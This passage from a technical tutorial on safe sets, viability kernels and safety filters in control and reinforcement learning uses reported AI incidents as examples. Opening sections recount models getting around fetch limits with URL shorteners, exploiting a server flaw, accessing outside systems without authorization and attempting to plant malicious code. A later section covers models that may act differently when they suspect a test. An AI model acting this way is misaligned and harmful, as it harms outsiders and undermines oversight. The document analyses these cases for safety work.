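The AI company Anthropic did so in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and in others it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says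 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Suppose the failure set contains every state in which a model has interfered with an outsider's website. While an evaluation has a live connection, some sequence of commands leads to a failure state, so no state in the evaluation is safe for every policy. If the connection is actually gone and the model has no other way to reach outside websites, no sequence of commands leads to a failure state, however the model was trained. Instructing the model to leave real websites alone would not achieve this, because it could ignore or misunderstand the instruction.

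An agent may also be able to get around partial restrictions. In some cases Anthropic describes, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits that blocked certain requests in its web-fetching tool. Fortune (2026) had reported in early September that Anthropic was cutting off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. That probably makes accidents rarer, but a state is safe for every policy only if none of the remaining traffic can cause one.

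It can be hard to tell whether an action is really unavailable to an agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

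These incidents show that proving a state is in the invariance kernel requires a complete list of what the agent can do, because one omission can make the proof worthless. An engineer can prove that a state is in the viability kernel by finding just one policy that stays safe, and can ignore all the other actions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used to deliberately provide internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's tests.

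Removing actions can also shrink the viability kernel. For example, a model that loses its connection after submitting a false form cannot withdraw it. Removing actions makes the agent less useful too. In an evaluation, a copy of a website can often replace the real one, but an agent that has to book a flight must be able to submit real forms, so it can also submit wrong ones.

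## States that are safe under the policy the agent follows

With the policy fixed, the safety of a state comes down to one number, the failure probability p(s, π). In the failure set this number is 1. Everywhere else it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely the policy and the environment are to lead there:

p(s, π) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) p(s′, π)

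Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. With finitely many states, this is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. For a state the agent never leaves, such as the Dock, the equation reduces to p = p, which any number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, which gives the Dock a failure probability of 0. If the policy depends on the past, the state must include the information about the past that the policy uses.

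The policy's safe set consists of the states where p is exactly 0. The deletion procedure finds it without any probabilities. Each pass now deletes every state from which the policy has some chance of leaving the current set.

Each policy's safe set lies between the two kernels. The union of all policies' safe sets is the viability kernel, and their intersection is the invariance kernel. If the agent can observe the state exactly, a policy that always picks a viable action has the whole viability kernel as its safe set. Otherwise, the union can be larger than the safe set of any single policy available to the agent. For example, the driver without memory at the fork is safe on one road by turning left and on the other by turning right. Both states are therefore in the union, but no policy available to this driver is safe in both.

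The five-state vehicle has six fixed policies. Three go back from the Ledge, and their safe set is the viability kernel, which consists of the Dock, the Road and the Ledge. Two would go forward from the Ledge but never drive there from the Road, so they are safe in the Dock and on the Road. The policy that always goes forward is safe only in the Dock, which is the invariance kernel.

### A vehicle that slips

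Policies that involve chance behave less predictably. Here are three vehicles, two of which occasionally go the wrong way on the Ledge:

| Vehicle | On the Road | On the Ledge | Failure probability from the Road | Failure probability from the Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | back | back | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttling | forward | back 99% of the time, otherwise forward | 1 | 1 |
| Wavering | back or forward, equally often | back 99% of the time, otherwise forward | about 0.01 | about 0.02 |

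For the shuttling vehicle, the equations are p(Road) = p(Ledge) and p(Ledge) = 0.99 p(Road) + 0.01. Their only solution is 1, so the vehicle is certain to crash. On average, it crashes after 100 visits to the Ledge, or 201 steps if it starts on the Road. Half of these vehicles crash by their 69th visit. A test of 50 visits would end without a crash about 60% of the time.

If the 1% is a slip, the vehicle's plan is to go forward from the Road and back from the Ledge, and this plan never takes it out of the viability kernel. The plan has the largest safe set that any policy can have. The policy the vehicle actually follows has the smallest. (If no controller could prevent the slip, it would belong to the environment, and the viability kernel would shrink to the Dock and the Road.)

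The wavering vehicle behaves the same way on the Ledge but has only a 2% chance of crashing from there, entirely because on the Road it soon turns back to the Dock and stays there. So a state's failure probability depends on what the policy does everywhere the agent might go afterwards, and an inspector who looked only at the vehicles' behaviour on the Ledge could not tell them apart. Their safe sets are also the same, containing only the Dock, because "safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero. Under that definition, a state with a 1% risk of crashing and one from which a crash is certain are both unsafe.

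### Passing a check once and passing it forever

A real controller cannot check infinitely many future steps, so it usually checks a short stretch, acts, and checks again. The feasibility theory of Yang and colleagues describes how passing such a check now relates to staying safe later.

The theory separates two constraints. The first comes from the task and nobody can alter it: the car must never touch the obstacle. The designer writes the second, a planning constraint, for the controller to use when it chooses an action. It might require that the predicted distance to the obstacle stay positive for the next second. "Feasible" refers to the planning constraint, and Yang and colleagues define it for states and for policies:

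- A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the planning constraint from there.
- A state is endlessly feasible if the controller will always be able to satisfy the constraint again, whichever of the complying policies it picks at each step.
- A policy is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the constraint from there.
- A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if it satisfies the constraint there and in every state it later reaches.

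Suppose the five-state vehicle's planning constraint forbids being in Crash now or within a set number of steps:

| Steps checked ahead | Initially feasible states | Endlessly feasible states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dock, Road, Ledge, Slide | Dock |
| 1 | Dock, Road, Ledge | Dock |
| 2 | Dock, Road, Ledge | Dock, Road, Ledge |

With a one-step check, driving forward from the Ledge complies, because the vehicle only gets as far as the Slide. No action complies at the Slide. The Road isn't endlessly feasible either, since a complying vehicle can drive from it to the Ledge and then to the Slide. A two-step check rules out driving forward from the Ledge, so a complying vehicle no longer reaches the Slide.

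Yang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all planning constraints no stricter than the task's own. Weakening such a constraint can only enlarge the initially feasible region and shrink the endlessly feasible one. When the check covers the whole future, both regions equal the viability kernel, which is the largest endlessly feasible region that any planning constraint can produce. They assume that each action has only one possible result.

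The endless feasibility of a state doesn't refer to a particular policy, but it isn't quite independent of policy. It covers every policy that complies with the planning constraint, and no others, so it works like an invariance kernel restricted to those policies. The advantage is that the state remains safe when the controller's objective changes, as long as the controller still satisfies the constraint.

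Four containment relations connect the regions:

1. The endlessly feasible states are a subset of the initially feasible ones, which in turn all lie outside the failure set.
2. For any policy, the states where it is endlessly feasible are a subset of those where it is initially feasible, and those are a subset of the initially feasible states.
3. The states where a policy is endlessly feasible all lie in the viability kernel.
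4. If a policy complies in every state where some policy could, it is endlessly feasible in every endlessly feasible state.

The condition in the fourth relation is easy to overlook. An informal passage in the tutorial states the relation for any policy, which is false. Under the two-step check, the Road and the Ledge are endlessly feasible, but the vehicle that always drives forward crashes from both because it violates the constraint on the Ledge. An agent that ignores the constraint or hasn't yet learned to satisfy it can therefore crash even from an endlessly feasible state.

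### A car that learns to brake

Yang and colleagues' braking experiment shows these regions for a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The state is the car's distance and speed. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses a deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s². Its objective penalizes the square of the deceleration, which favors braking as gently as possible.

Researchers compared two kinds of controller. The first used model predictive control, which computed a new ten-step plan at every step and carried out only the plan's first action. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To map the feasible regions of the first controller, the researchers started a simulated run from every state and recorded what happened.

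When the planning constraint covered only a few steps, the first controller crashed from states where full braking would have stopped the car. Each plan was optimal but too short to account for the wall ahead. As the constraint covered more steps, the region where the controller stayed safe grew and the initially feasible region shrank. At ten steps, or one second, both regions nearly matched the viability kernel.

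The neural network had the ten-step constraint from the start, and only training changed its safe region. After 10 iterations the region was small, and fast-moving cars crashed from many states in the kernel. In some states the network satisfied the one-second check, but the car still crashed later. After 10,000 iterations the region was close to the first controller's.

A planning constraint can also be too strict. Some of the constraints required the distance to exceed k·v², where v is the speed. With k = 0.05, k·v² equals the stopping distance, which is 20 m for a car at 20 m/s. With k = 0.5, the required distance at that speed is 200 m, and the controller's feasible region excludes many states from which the car could easily stop.

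How a policy behaves inside its safe set can't be inferred from the set alone. In one comparison, two constraints gave the first controller the same feasible region, but the car braked earlier under one of them. That constraint limited how quickly the safety margin could shrink, while the other let the car keep its speed until it reached the region's border.

The experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it. It has two variables, no noise and a known model of the car, so the viability kernel has a simple formula that everything else can be compared with, a benchmark most systems lack.

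### Growing the safe set during training

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method based on the safe set of the current policy. Ordinary policy iteration alternates between calculating how much reward the current policy earns from each state and changing the policy to earn more. This method adds a step between the two that identifies the states where the current policy is safe.

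The function F(s) = γ^N can identify this region, where N is the number of steps until the policy first fails from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. F is 1 in the failure set and gets smaller the further off failure is. It is 0 exactly where the policy never fails. For the vehicle that always drives forward, with γ = 0.9, F is 0.729 on the Road, 0.81 on the Ledge, 0.9 on the Slide and 0 in the Dock, so the vehicle's safe set is the Dock.

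The method then updates the policy. Inside that set, the new policy takes the most rewarding action that keeps the next state in the set. Outside it, the new policy takes the action that leads to the lowest F, regardless of reward. On the Road, the vehicle now goes back, since the Dock has the lowest F. On the Ledge it also goes back, because 0.729 is less than 0.9. After one update, the policy's safe set has grown from the Dock to the entire viability kernel.

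This kind of update can't shrink the safe set. In every state of the old set, the old policy had an action that stayed inside, so the new policy always has at least one such action to choose from and never leaves the old set once it is there. Any state with an action leading into the old set also joins the new one. Yang and colleagues prove that the set keeps growing this way until it reaches the viability kernel, and that the rewards rise at the same time.

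Other methods have trouble with partly trained policies. Some require every intermediate policy to meet the final safety constraint, which a randomly initialized policy usually can't do. Others turn the constraint into a penalty and adjust its weight during training, but their guarantees hold only after training has converged, and violations tend to rise and fall before then. Feasible policy iteration requires only that each new policy be safe wherever the previous one was. The goal of training, the viability kernel, doesn't depend on any policy, but the method reaches it by tracking where each successive policy is safe.

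The proof assumes finitely many states, deterministic actions, and exact calculations. Yang and colleagues report no violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer than competing methods on high-dimensional ones, where neural networks only approximate F. The assumption of deterministic actions also matters. Suppose the five-state vehicle earns a reward for each visit to the Ledge. The method will then teach it to shuttle between the Road and the Ledge, which is safe if actions are deterministic. But with a 1% chance of slipping, the vehicle will eventually crash.

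### One situation, several models

Language models provide a case in which the situation stays the same and the policy changes. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and all the other models together accounted for one. If such an action counts as failure, the starting state was outside the invariance kernel but inside the viability kernel, because a model could stay within the exercise. For Mythos 5, the probability of failure from that state was about 20%.

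In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulation with seven models. Six frequently continued the attack, but the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did.

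In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the models again differed widely in how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

A rate of 0% in these scenarios is weak evidence that a model is safe in others. GPT-5.5, one of the six models that attacked in the replay, mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning when it held back in the 100 scenarios, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in a test of alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether these models had improved or had only recognized the test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a simulated situation and a real one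 are different states for its policy, and a low failure probability in one is weak evidence of a low failure probability in the other.

Asking a model about its own policy doesn't solve the problem, because what it says it should do can differ from what it does. Given enough added evidence that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. But when it continued the task with the same evidence, it attacked in every run. When the notes it was working from also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

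### Choosing the next action

Failure probabilities can also help an agent decide what to do next. Suppose the shuttling vehicle is on the Road and can reconsider one move before resuming its usual policy. It will certainly crash eventually if it goes forward or stays, but it will be safe in the Dock if it goes back. Yet all three moves are viable, since each leaves some policy that avoids the crash. Whether going forward or staying is acceptable depends on whether the vehicle should judge a move by what it could do afterwards or by what it will do.

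The calculation of what the agent will do has to include any later reconsideration. A vehicle that reconsiders every time it is on the Road will always go back, so the old failure probabilities no longer apply. For example, its risk from the Ledge is 1% instead of 100%.

Cliff walking, a well-known example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, involves the same choice. An agent moves across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move and 100 for stepping onto a cliff square, which also sends it back to the start. It is still exploring, so on 10% of its moves it picks one of the four directions at random.

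Two learning algorithms solve this problem differently. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the points the agent will collect after taking action a in state s. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, each one adjusts the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Q-learning estimates the value of a move by assuming the agent will act as well as possible from then on, so it learns the shortest route, 13 moves along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa bases its estimate on what the agent actually does next, including random moves, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

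The detour loses fewer points on average. On each of the ten squares next to the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, so its chance of falling during one crossing is about 22%. At 100 points per fall, it loses an average of about 22 points per crossing to falls. A route along the top row takes 17 moves, so the agent loses only 4 more points for moves than on the short route, and it would need several unlucky moves in a row to fall.

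While the agent is still exploring, it earns more reward with Sarsa, even though Q-learning has correctly found the best route for an agent that makes no random moves. Both algorithms represent the cliff correctly, but only Sarsa accounts for the random moves the agent makes during training. If exploration gradually stops, both algorithms settle on the route along the cliff's edge.

### Professor Procrastinate

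Moral philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, namely whether an agent should count on later actions that it could take but won't. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the debate. The comparison with safe sets is only an analogy, because the philosophers ask what a person is obliged to do, and they rank outcomes from best to worst instead of dividing states into safe and unsafe ones.

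The standard case comes from Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes the review, the student will get no job. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off until it is too late.

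Possibilists hold that the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available to her. Actualists hold that she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. In the analogy, possibilism corresponds to the viability kernel and actualism to the safe set of the agent's own policy. Both sides can accept the same facts about the professor's abilities and habits.

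The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees to review the student's work, as possibilism recommends, the student gets no review because she won't write it. Possibilism still recommends agreeing even if the student would die without the review. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and perhaps also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

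A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should advise her to decline. Some possibilists accept this. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that an adviser must also do the best she can, and that the best advice is sometimes false. In his example, a child always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

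This reply matters for the analogy because an engineer deciding whether to let a vehicle onto the Road is more like the adviser than the professor. She has to take the vehicle's future behaviour as given, at least until someone retrains it. Even if she is a possibilist about her own conduct, she should therefore use the failure probability of the policy the vehicle will follow, since the two schools disagree only about an agent's plans for itself.

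Actualism has the opposite problem of excusing bad character. Procrastinate escapes the obligation to help her student because she is disposed not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example, in which a murderer could kill nobody but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. On the actualist view, he should kill one today.

A policy-specific safe set can mislead about the source of danger. Imagine a controller that drives off the road whenever its operator overrides it. Under this policy, leaving the controller alone is safe and overriding it isn't, so judging by its safe set, every intervention would be unsafe. The safe set would be accurate, and an operator with no other option should take it seriously, but it wouldn't show that the controller causes the danger. Comparing the safe set with the viability kernel does show this, because the states after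 an override are in the kernel but not in the safe set.

### What the agent can settle now

Actualism also needs a rule about which facts to treat as fixed. Goldman showed this with the example of Jones, who is driving behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Her best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating. Changing lanes would disrupt traffic, though less if she also accelerated. Her worst option is to stay in her lane and accelerate, because she would hit the truck.

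Jones is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she does both, she hits the truck. Goldman concluded that when we decide what someone ought to do at this moment, we shouldn't treat what she is freely doing at this moment as fixed. We have to compare complete actions. Engineers can make the same mistake if one team certifies the steering assuming the throttle stays as it is, and another certifies the throttle assuming the steering stays as it is.

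Securitism extends this idea to the future and takes a position between the other two. In Douglas Portmore's (2011) version, a course of action counts as an option only if the agent can secure it now. Roughly, she must be able to form an intention today that would lead her to carry it out, without holding any attitudes she shouldn't have. If a firm decision today would lead Procrastinate to write the review, she should agree and make that decision, even if she would otherwise have agreed without intending to write it. If no decision she could make today would lead her to write it, she should decline.

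Let Π_now be the set of policies that the agent could adopt now and would then follow. A state is safe relative to Π_now if p(s, π) = 0 for at least one policy π in Π_now. The set of these states is the viability kernel if Π_now contains every policy, and the safe set of the agent's current policy if Π_now contains only that policy. In all other cases it lies between the two.

The driver who dislikes hard stops is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Whether this state is safe depends on how strong the dislike is. It is safe if the driver can decide to brake hard and will then do it. If the driver would stop braking hard as soon as the seat belt tightened, the state is unsafe even though the brakes work. In the other example, suppose nothing the shuttling vehicle decides now can prevent a later slip on the Ledge. The Ledge is then unsafe, but the Road is still safe because the vehicle can go back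 to the Dock at once. With a new controller that never slips, the Ledge would be safe too.

Critics object that securitism still lets people off too lightly. Under it, someone who cannot now control her vices has fewer obligations than someone who could resist them, and she can be required to do terrible things if they are the best option she can secure. Another problem is that its verdicts can change over time, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Jacob Ross. Kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character, and nothing she decides today can ensure that she will kill nobody five years from now. The best she can secure is to kill one person instead of two. When the day comes, however, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Portmore's view therefore permits a plan today that includes one killing, but forbids that killing when the time comes.

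The safe set based on Π_now can also change over time, since the policies an agent can adopt and keep to may be different next year. A driver who cannot commit today to braking hard next winter may be able to commit to it when winter comes. Anyone who certifies a state as safe in this sense has to specify which policies the agent can commit to, and as of what date.

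## Safety filters: one safe set for every policy

A state in the viability kernel is safe only for an agent that keeps choosing viable actions. Designers can enforce this without knowing the agent's policy by placing a safety filter between the agent and its motors. The filter lets an action through only if it is sure to keep the state in the kernel, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. With the filter in place, an agent that starts in the kernel stays there whatever its policy. Every state that was safe under at least one policy is therefore safe under all of them, so the invariance kernel of the filtered system is the whole viability kernel of the original one.

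A filter removes actions, as cutting off a model's web access does, but only in the states where they would be dangerous. The five-state vehicle can still drive forward on the Road and loses that option only on the Ledge.

### The loop

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a filter into a monitor that rates the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. In the simplest design, the following happens at every time step:

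1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter works out which states the action could lead to and checks whether all of them are in the kernel.
3. If they are, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a viable action.
4. The environment responds with a new state.

Suppose the vehicle that always drives forward starts on the Road:

| Step | State | Proposed action | Would lead to | Executed action |
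|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | forward | Ledge (in the kernel) | forward |
| 2 | Ledge | forward | Slide (outside the kernel) | back |
| 3 | Road | forward | Ledge (in the kernel) | forward |
| 4 | Ledge | forward | Slide (outside the kernel) | back |

Without the filter, this vehicle would be in Crash after three steps. With it, the vehicle moves back and forth between the Road and the Ledge forever. It stays safe but makes no progress, and the filter overrides every second decision. Engineers call this kind of oscillation "chattering", and it can occur when a policy doesn't account for the filter.

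The filter's position also matters, because it can only correct errors made before it checks the action. The shuttling vehicle goes the wrong way on the Ledge 1% of the time. If the controller chooses the wrong direction, the filter catches the error, and the probability of failure from the Road falls from 1 to 0. If the wheels slip after the filter has approved "back", the filter can't correct the error, so it must keep the vehicle off the Ledge altogether.

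Some filters give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while others correct the action it proposes. For the second kind, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose the replacement: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Any viable action is enough for safety, but a fixed action has to be viable everywhere in the kernel. "Stay" would not work as the fixed action, because the vehicle can't stay on the Ledge.

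### Why checking one step is enough

The one-step check in an earlier example failed because it tested only for a crash within the next step, so it let the vehicle drive from the Ledge onto the Slide. The filter also checks only one step ahead, but it tests whether the next state is in the kernel, which is computed by taking the whole future into account.

An agent that starts in the kernel and takes only viable actions stays there, so it never fails and the filter always has at least one viable action to allow.

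The filter also never blocks an action proposed by a policy that is already safe. Suppose a policy has some chance of reaching a state in the kernel and choosing a non-viable action there. That action could take the agent outside the kernel, where every policy has some chance of failing. The policy therefore had some chance of failing from the start, so it wasn't safe.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proved both properties for shields and called them correctness and minimum interference. Heck and colleagues state the same result for policies that choose at random or remember the past. Neither property requires information about the policy, since the filter needs only the current state, the proposed action and the kernel.

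Both proofs depend on the accepted risk being exactly zero. Once a policy has any chance of leaving the kernel, no amount of caution in other states can bring its failure probability back to zero, so whether the filter should block an action doesn't depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere. If designers accept some risk, caution in some states can offset risk in others, and a filter can no longer guarantee both properties in general. However, a zero-risk filter must block even an action with a one-in-a-million chance of leading out of the kernel.

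### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but starts with no information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The shield's designers need only a rough model of the water, in which between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. They don't need to know anything about the heater. From this model and the safety rules, they construct a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the flows and the shield chooses the valve position. The states from which the shield can always win serve as the viability kernel.

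The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of filling add at most 6 litres, which brings the level to 99. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank might reach its limit before the valve is allowed to close. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before a closed valve is allowed to open again. To apply these rules, the state must include both the current water level and how long ago the valve last moved.

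The shield sometimes blocks actions that would have been harmless. Closing the valve at 3 litres does no harm if nobody is using hot water, but the shield blocks it because, under the model, somebody might start. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimum interference relative to the model, meaning that for every action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far would make that action risky whatever the learner did next. A more exact model of the outflow could produce a shield that blocks fewer actions.

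### Learning inside the filter

A filter changes what a learning agent experiences. On the Ledge, "forward" now takes the vehicle back to the Road. Many researchers have assumed that this must hamper learning or limit how well the agent can eventually perform. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not lower the performance an agent can reach in the long run, compared with the best safe policy. A perfect filter φ takes a state s in the kernel and a proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) that meets two conditions:

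- φ(s, a) is viable, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is viable.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent then faces a new decision process, the filtered one, whose states are those of the kernel. All the original actions are available in it, and none of them is dangerous. The theorem makes three claims:

- **Safe learning:** whatever policies a learning algorithm tries out during training, the state never leaves the kernel.
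- **Convergence:** an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality:** if a policy comes within ε of the highest achievable reward in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

Safe learning follows from the argument about one-step checks. Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, with bounded rewards and with probabilities that don't change over time. (The algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold there.) For optimality, the proof compares two equations for the highest achievable value V(s), where r is the reward for a step, E denotes an average over chance, and a factor γ below 1 discounts later rewards:

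Original process, safe policies only: V(s) = max over viable a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Filtered process: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

In the filtered process, s′ is the state that follows the executed action φ(s, a). As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the viable actions as values, so the two maxima cover the same options. The equations are therefore equivalent, and because γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution.

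The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so an agent without a filter may still get more reward by taking risks. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns, and it holds only while the filter stays on. On the Ledge, a filtered agent gets the same result from proposing "forward" as from proposing "back", so it has no reason to learn the difference. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the learner for blocked proposals, but this doesn't guarantee that its final policy avoids unsafe actions. They conclude that the filter has to stay on after training, which is harder to ensure for an agent that can modify itself.

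The experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods. In one task, a small robot car drives to a target without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it drives along a circle as fast as it can without crossing a wall. The car's observations consist of 72 numbers in the target task and 40 in the circle task, far too many for computing the kernel on a grid. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates the safety margin, and built two filters from them:

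- The **value-based filter** relies on the network's estimate of the margin.
- The **rollout filter** simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe, which in these tasks means coming to a stop.

They trained each method with five random seeds per task. Cars with the rollout filter never violated a safety constraint while learning either task. Cars with the value-based filter sometimes did, because the network's estimates contain errors, but less often than cars trained by two methods without a filter. The first, soft actor-critic, is a standard algorithm that here discouraged violations only by ending the run. The second, constrained policy optimization, keeps the expected number of violations within a set limit.

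The filters did not lower the rewards. In the target task, the filtered cars did at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, cars with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most. The researchers think this is because driving fast near a wall leads to many collisions, and the filter prevents these wasted attempts.

These results agree with the theorem but don't test it directly, since neither filter was perfect. The rollout filter is safe if its simulation is accurate, but it can reject viable actions when the fallback policy isn't good enough to save the car afterwards. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policies, which took 100,000 steps for the target and 150,000 for the circle, and not the 2 million steps used earlier to train the fallback policy. For a physical robot without a good simulator, that earlier training could be the more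 dangerous stage.

### Many proposals, one outcome

Suppose the car with good brakes is travelling at 20 m/s and is exactly 25 m from the wall. Only full braking at 8 m/s² is viable, so a filter turns every gentler proposal into full braking. The learner gets the same result whether it proposes 2 m/s² or 7 m/s², and nothing in the reward indicates that 7 was closer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this "action aliasing". It doesn't make the car less safe, but it can slow or derail learning.

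Markgraf and colleagues study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, and compare two ways of training with them. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem above, so that the learning algorithm receives only the results of its proposed actions. The designer can also build the filter into the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Under mild assumptions, the highest achievable reward is the same in both cases.

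Aliasing affects the two designs differently. With the filter in the policy, the gradient is computed through the filter. Changing the proposal from 2 m/s² to 3 m/s² has no effect on the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero and the algorithm doesn't adjust the proposal. With the filter in the environment, the algorithm estimates how good each proposal is. A perfect estimate would be the same for both proposals, but an imperfect one often differs slightly, and following that difference can move the learner out of the range of proposals that produce the same action.

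Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They had proved that the two designs produce identical updates for A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random and estimates only the value of states, and the results matched. For TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

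The usual remedy is to penalize the learner according to how far the filter shifts its proposed action. With remedies of this kind, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment on each task. But a penalty changes the agent's objective. In the obstacle task, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles, the remedies slightly lowered the rewards for A2C.

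Cao and colleagues avoid an abrupt switch between the agent's action and the fallback action by blending the two. The executed action is (1 − λ) times the agent's action plus λ times the fallback action, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The agent therefore still gets some information to learn from while the filter intervenes. However, mixing a safe action with an unsafe one doesn't necessarily give a safe result, and the formula for λ aims only to keep the chance of an unsafe action below a chosen limit. A strict guarantee still requires a point at which the fallback takes over completely.

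### Backup policies

Nobody can compute the exact kernel for most real machines. Designers can instead start from a single backup policy b that they understand well, such as braking to a stop. The filter allows an action if b would be safe from every state the action could lead to. Otherwise it runs b. The rollout filter works this way, with the trained fallback policy as b.

Let S_b be the safe set of b. If the agent starts in S_b, any action that the filter accepts leads to a state in S_b, and so does any action that b takes. Every policy run through this filter is therefore safe if it starts in S_b. The definition of S_b refers to a policy, but the designers choose that policy and can fix it in advance, without knowing what the agent will do.

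S_b always lies inside the viability kernel and is often much smaller. If the car's backup brakes at only 4 m/s² for passenger comfort, it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter intervenes twice as far from the wall as necessary. For the five-state vehicle, a backup that stays in place on the Road but would drive forward from the Ledge has a safe set of only the Dock and the Road. The filter therefore keeps the vehicle off the Ledge, although a vehicle with a better backup could go there and return.

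A filter of this kind can block safe policies, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it. At best, the agent learns the most rewarding policy that stays within S_b. Designers can enlarge this set by using several backups, such as one that brakes and one that steers around obstacles. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* notes that the union of two control constraints is also a control constraint. The filter can therefore accept an action if every state it could lead to is safe under at least one backup, provided the filter then uses a backup that works in the state reached.

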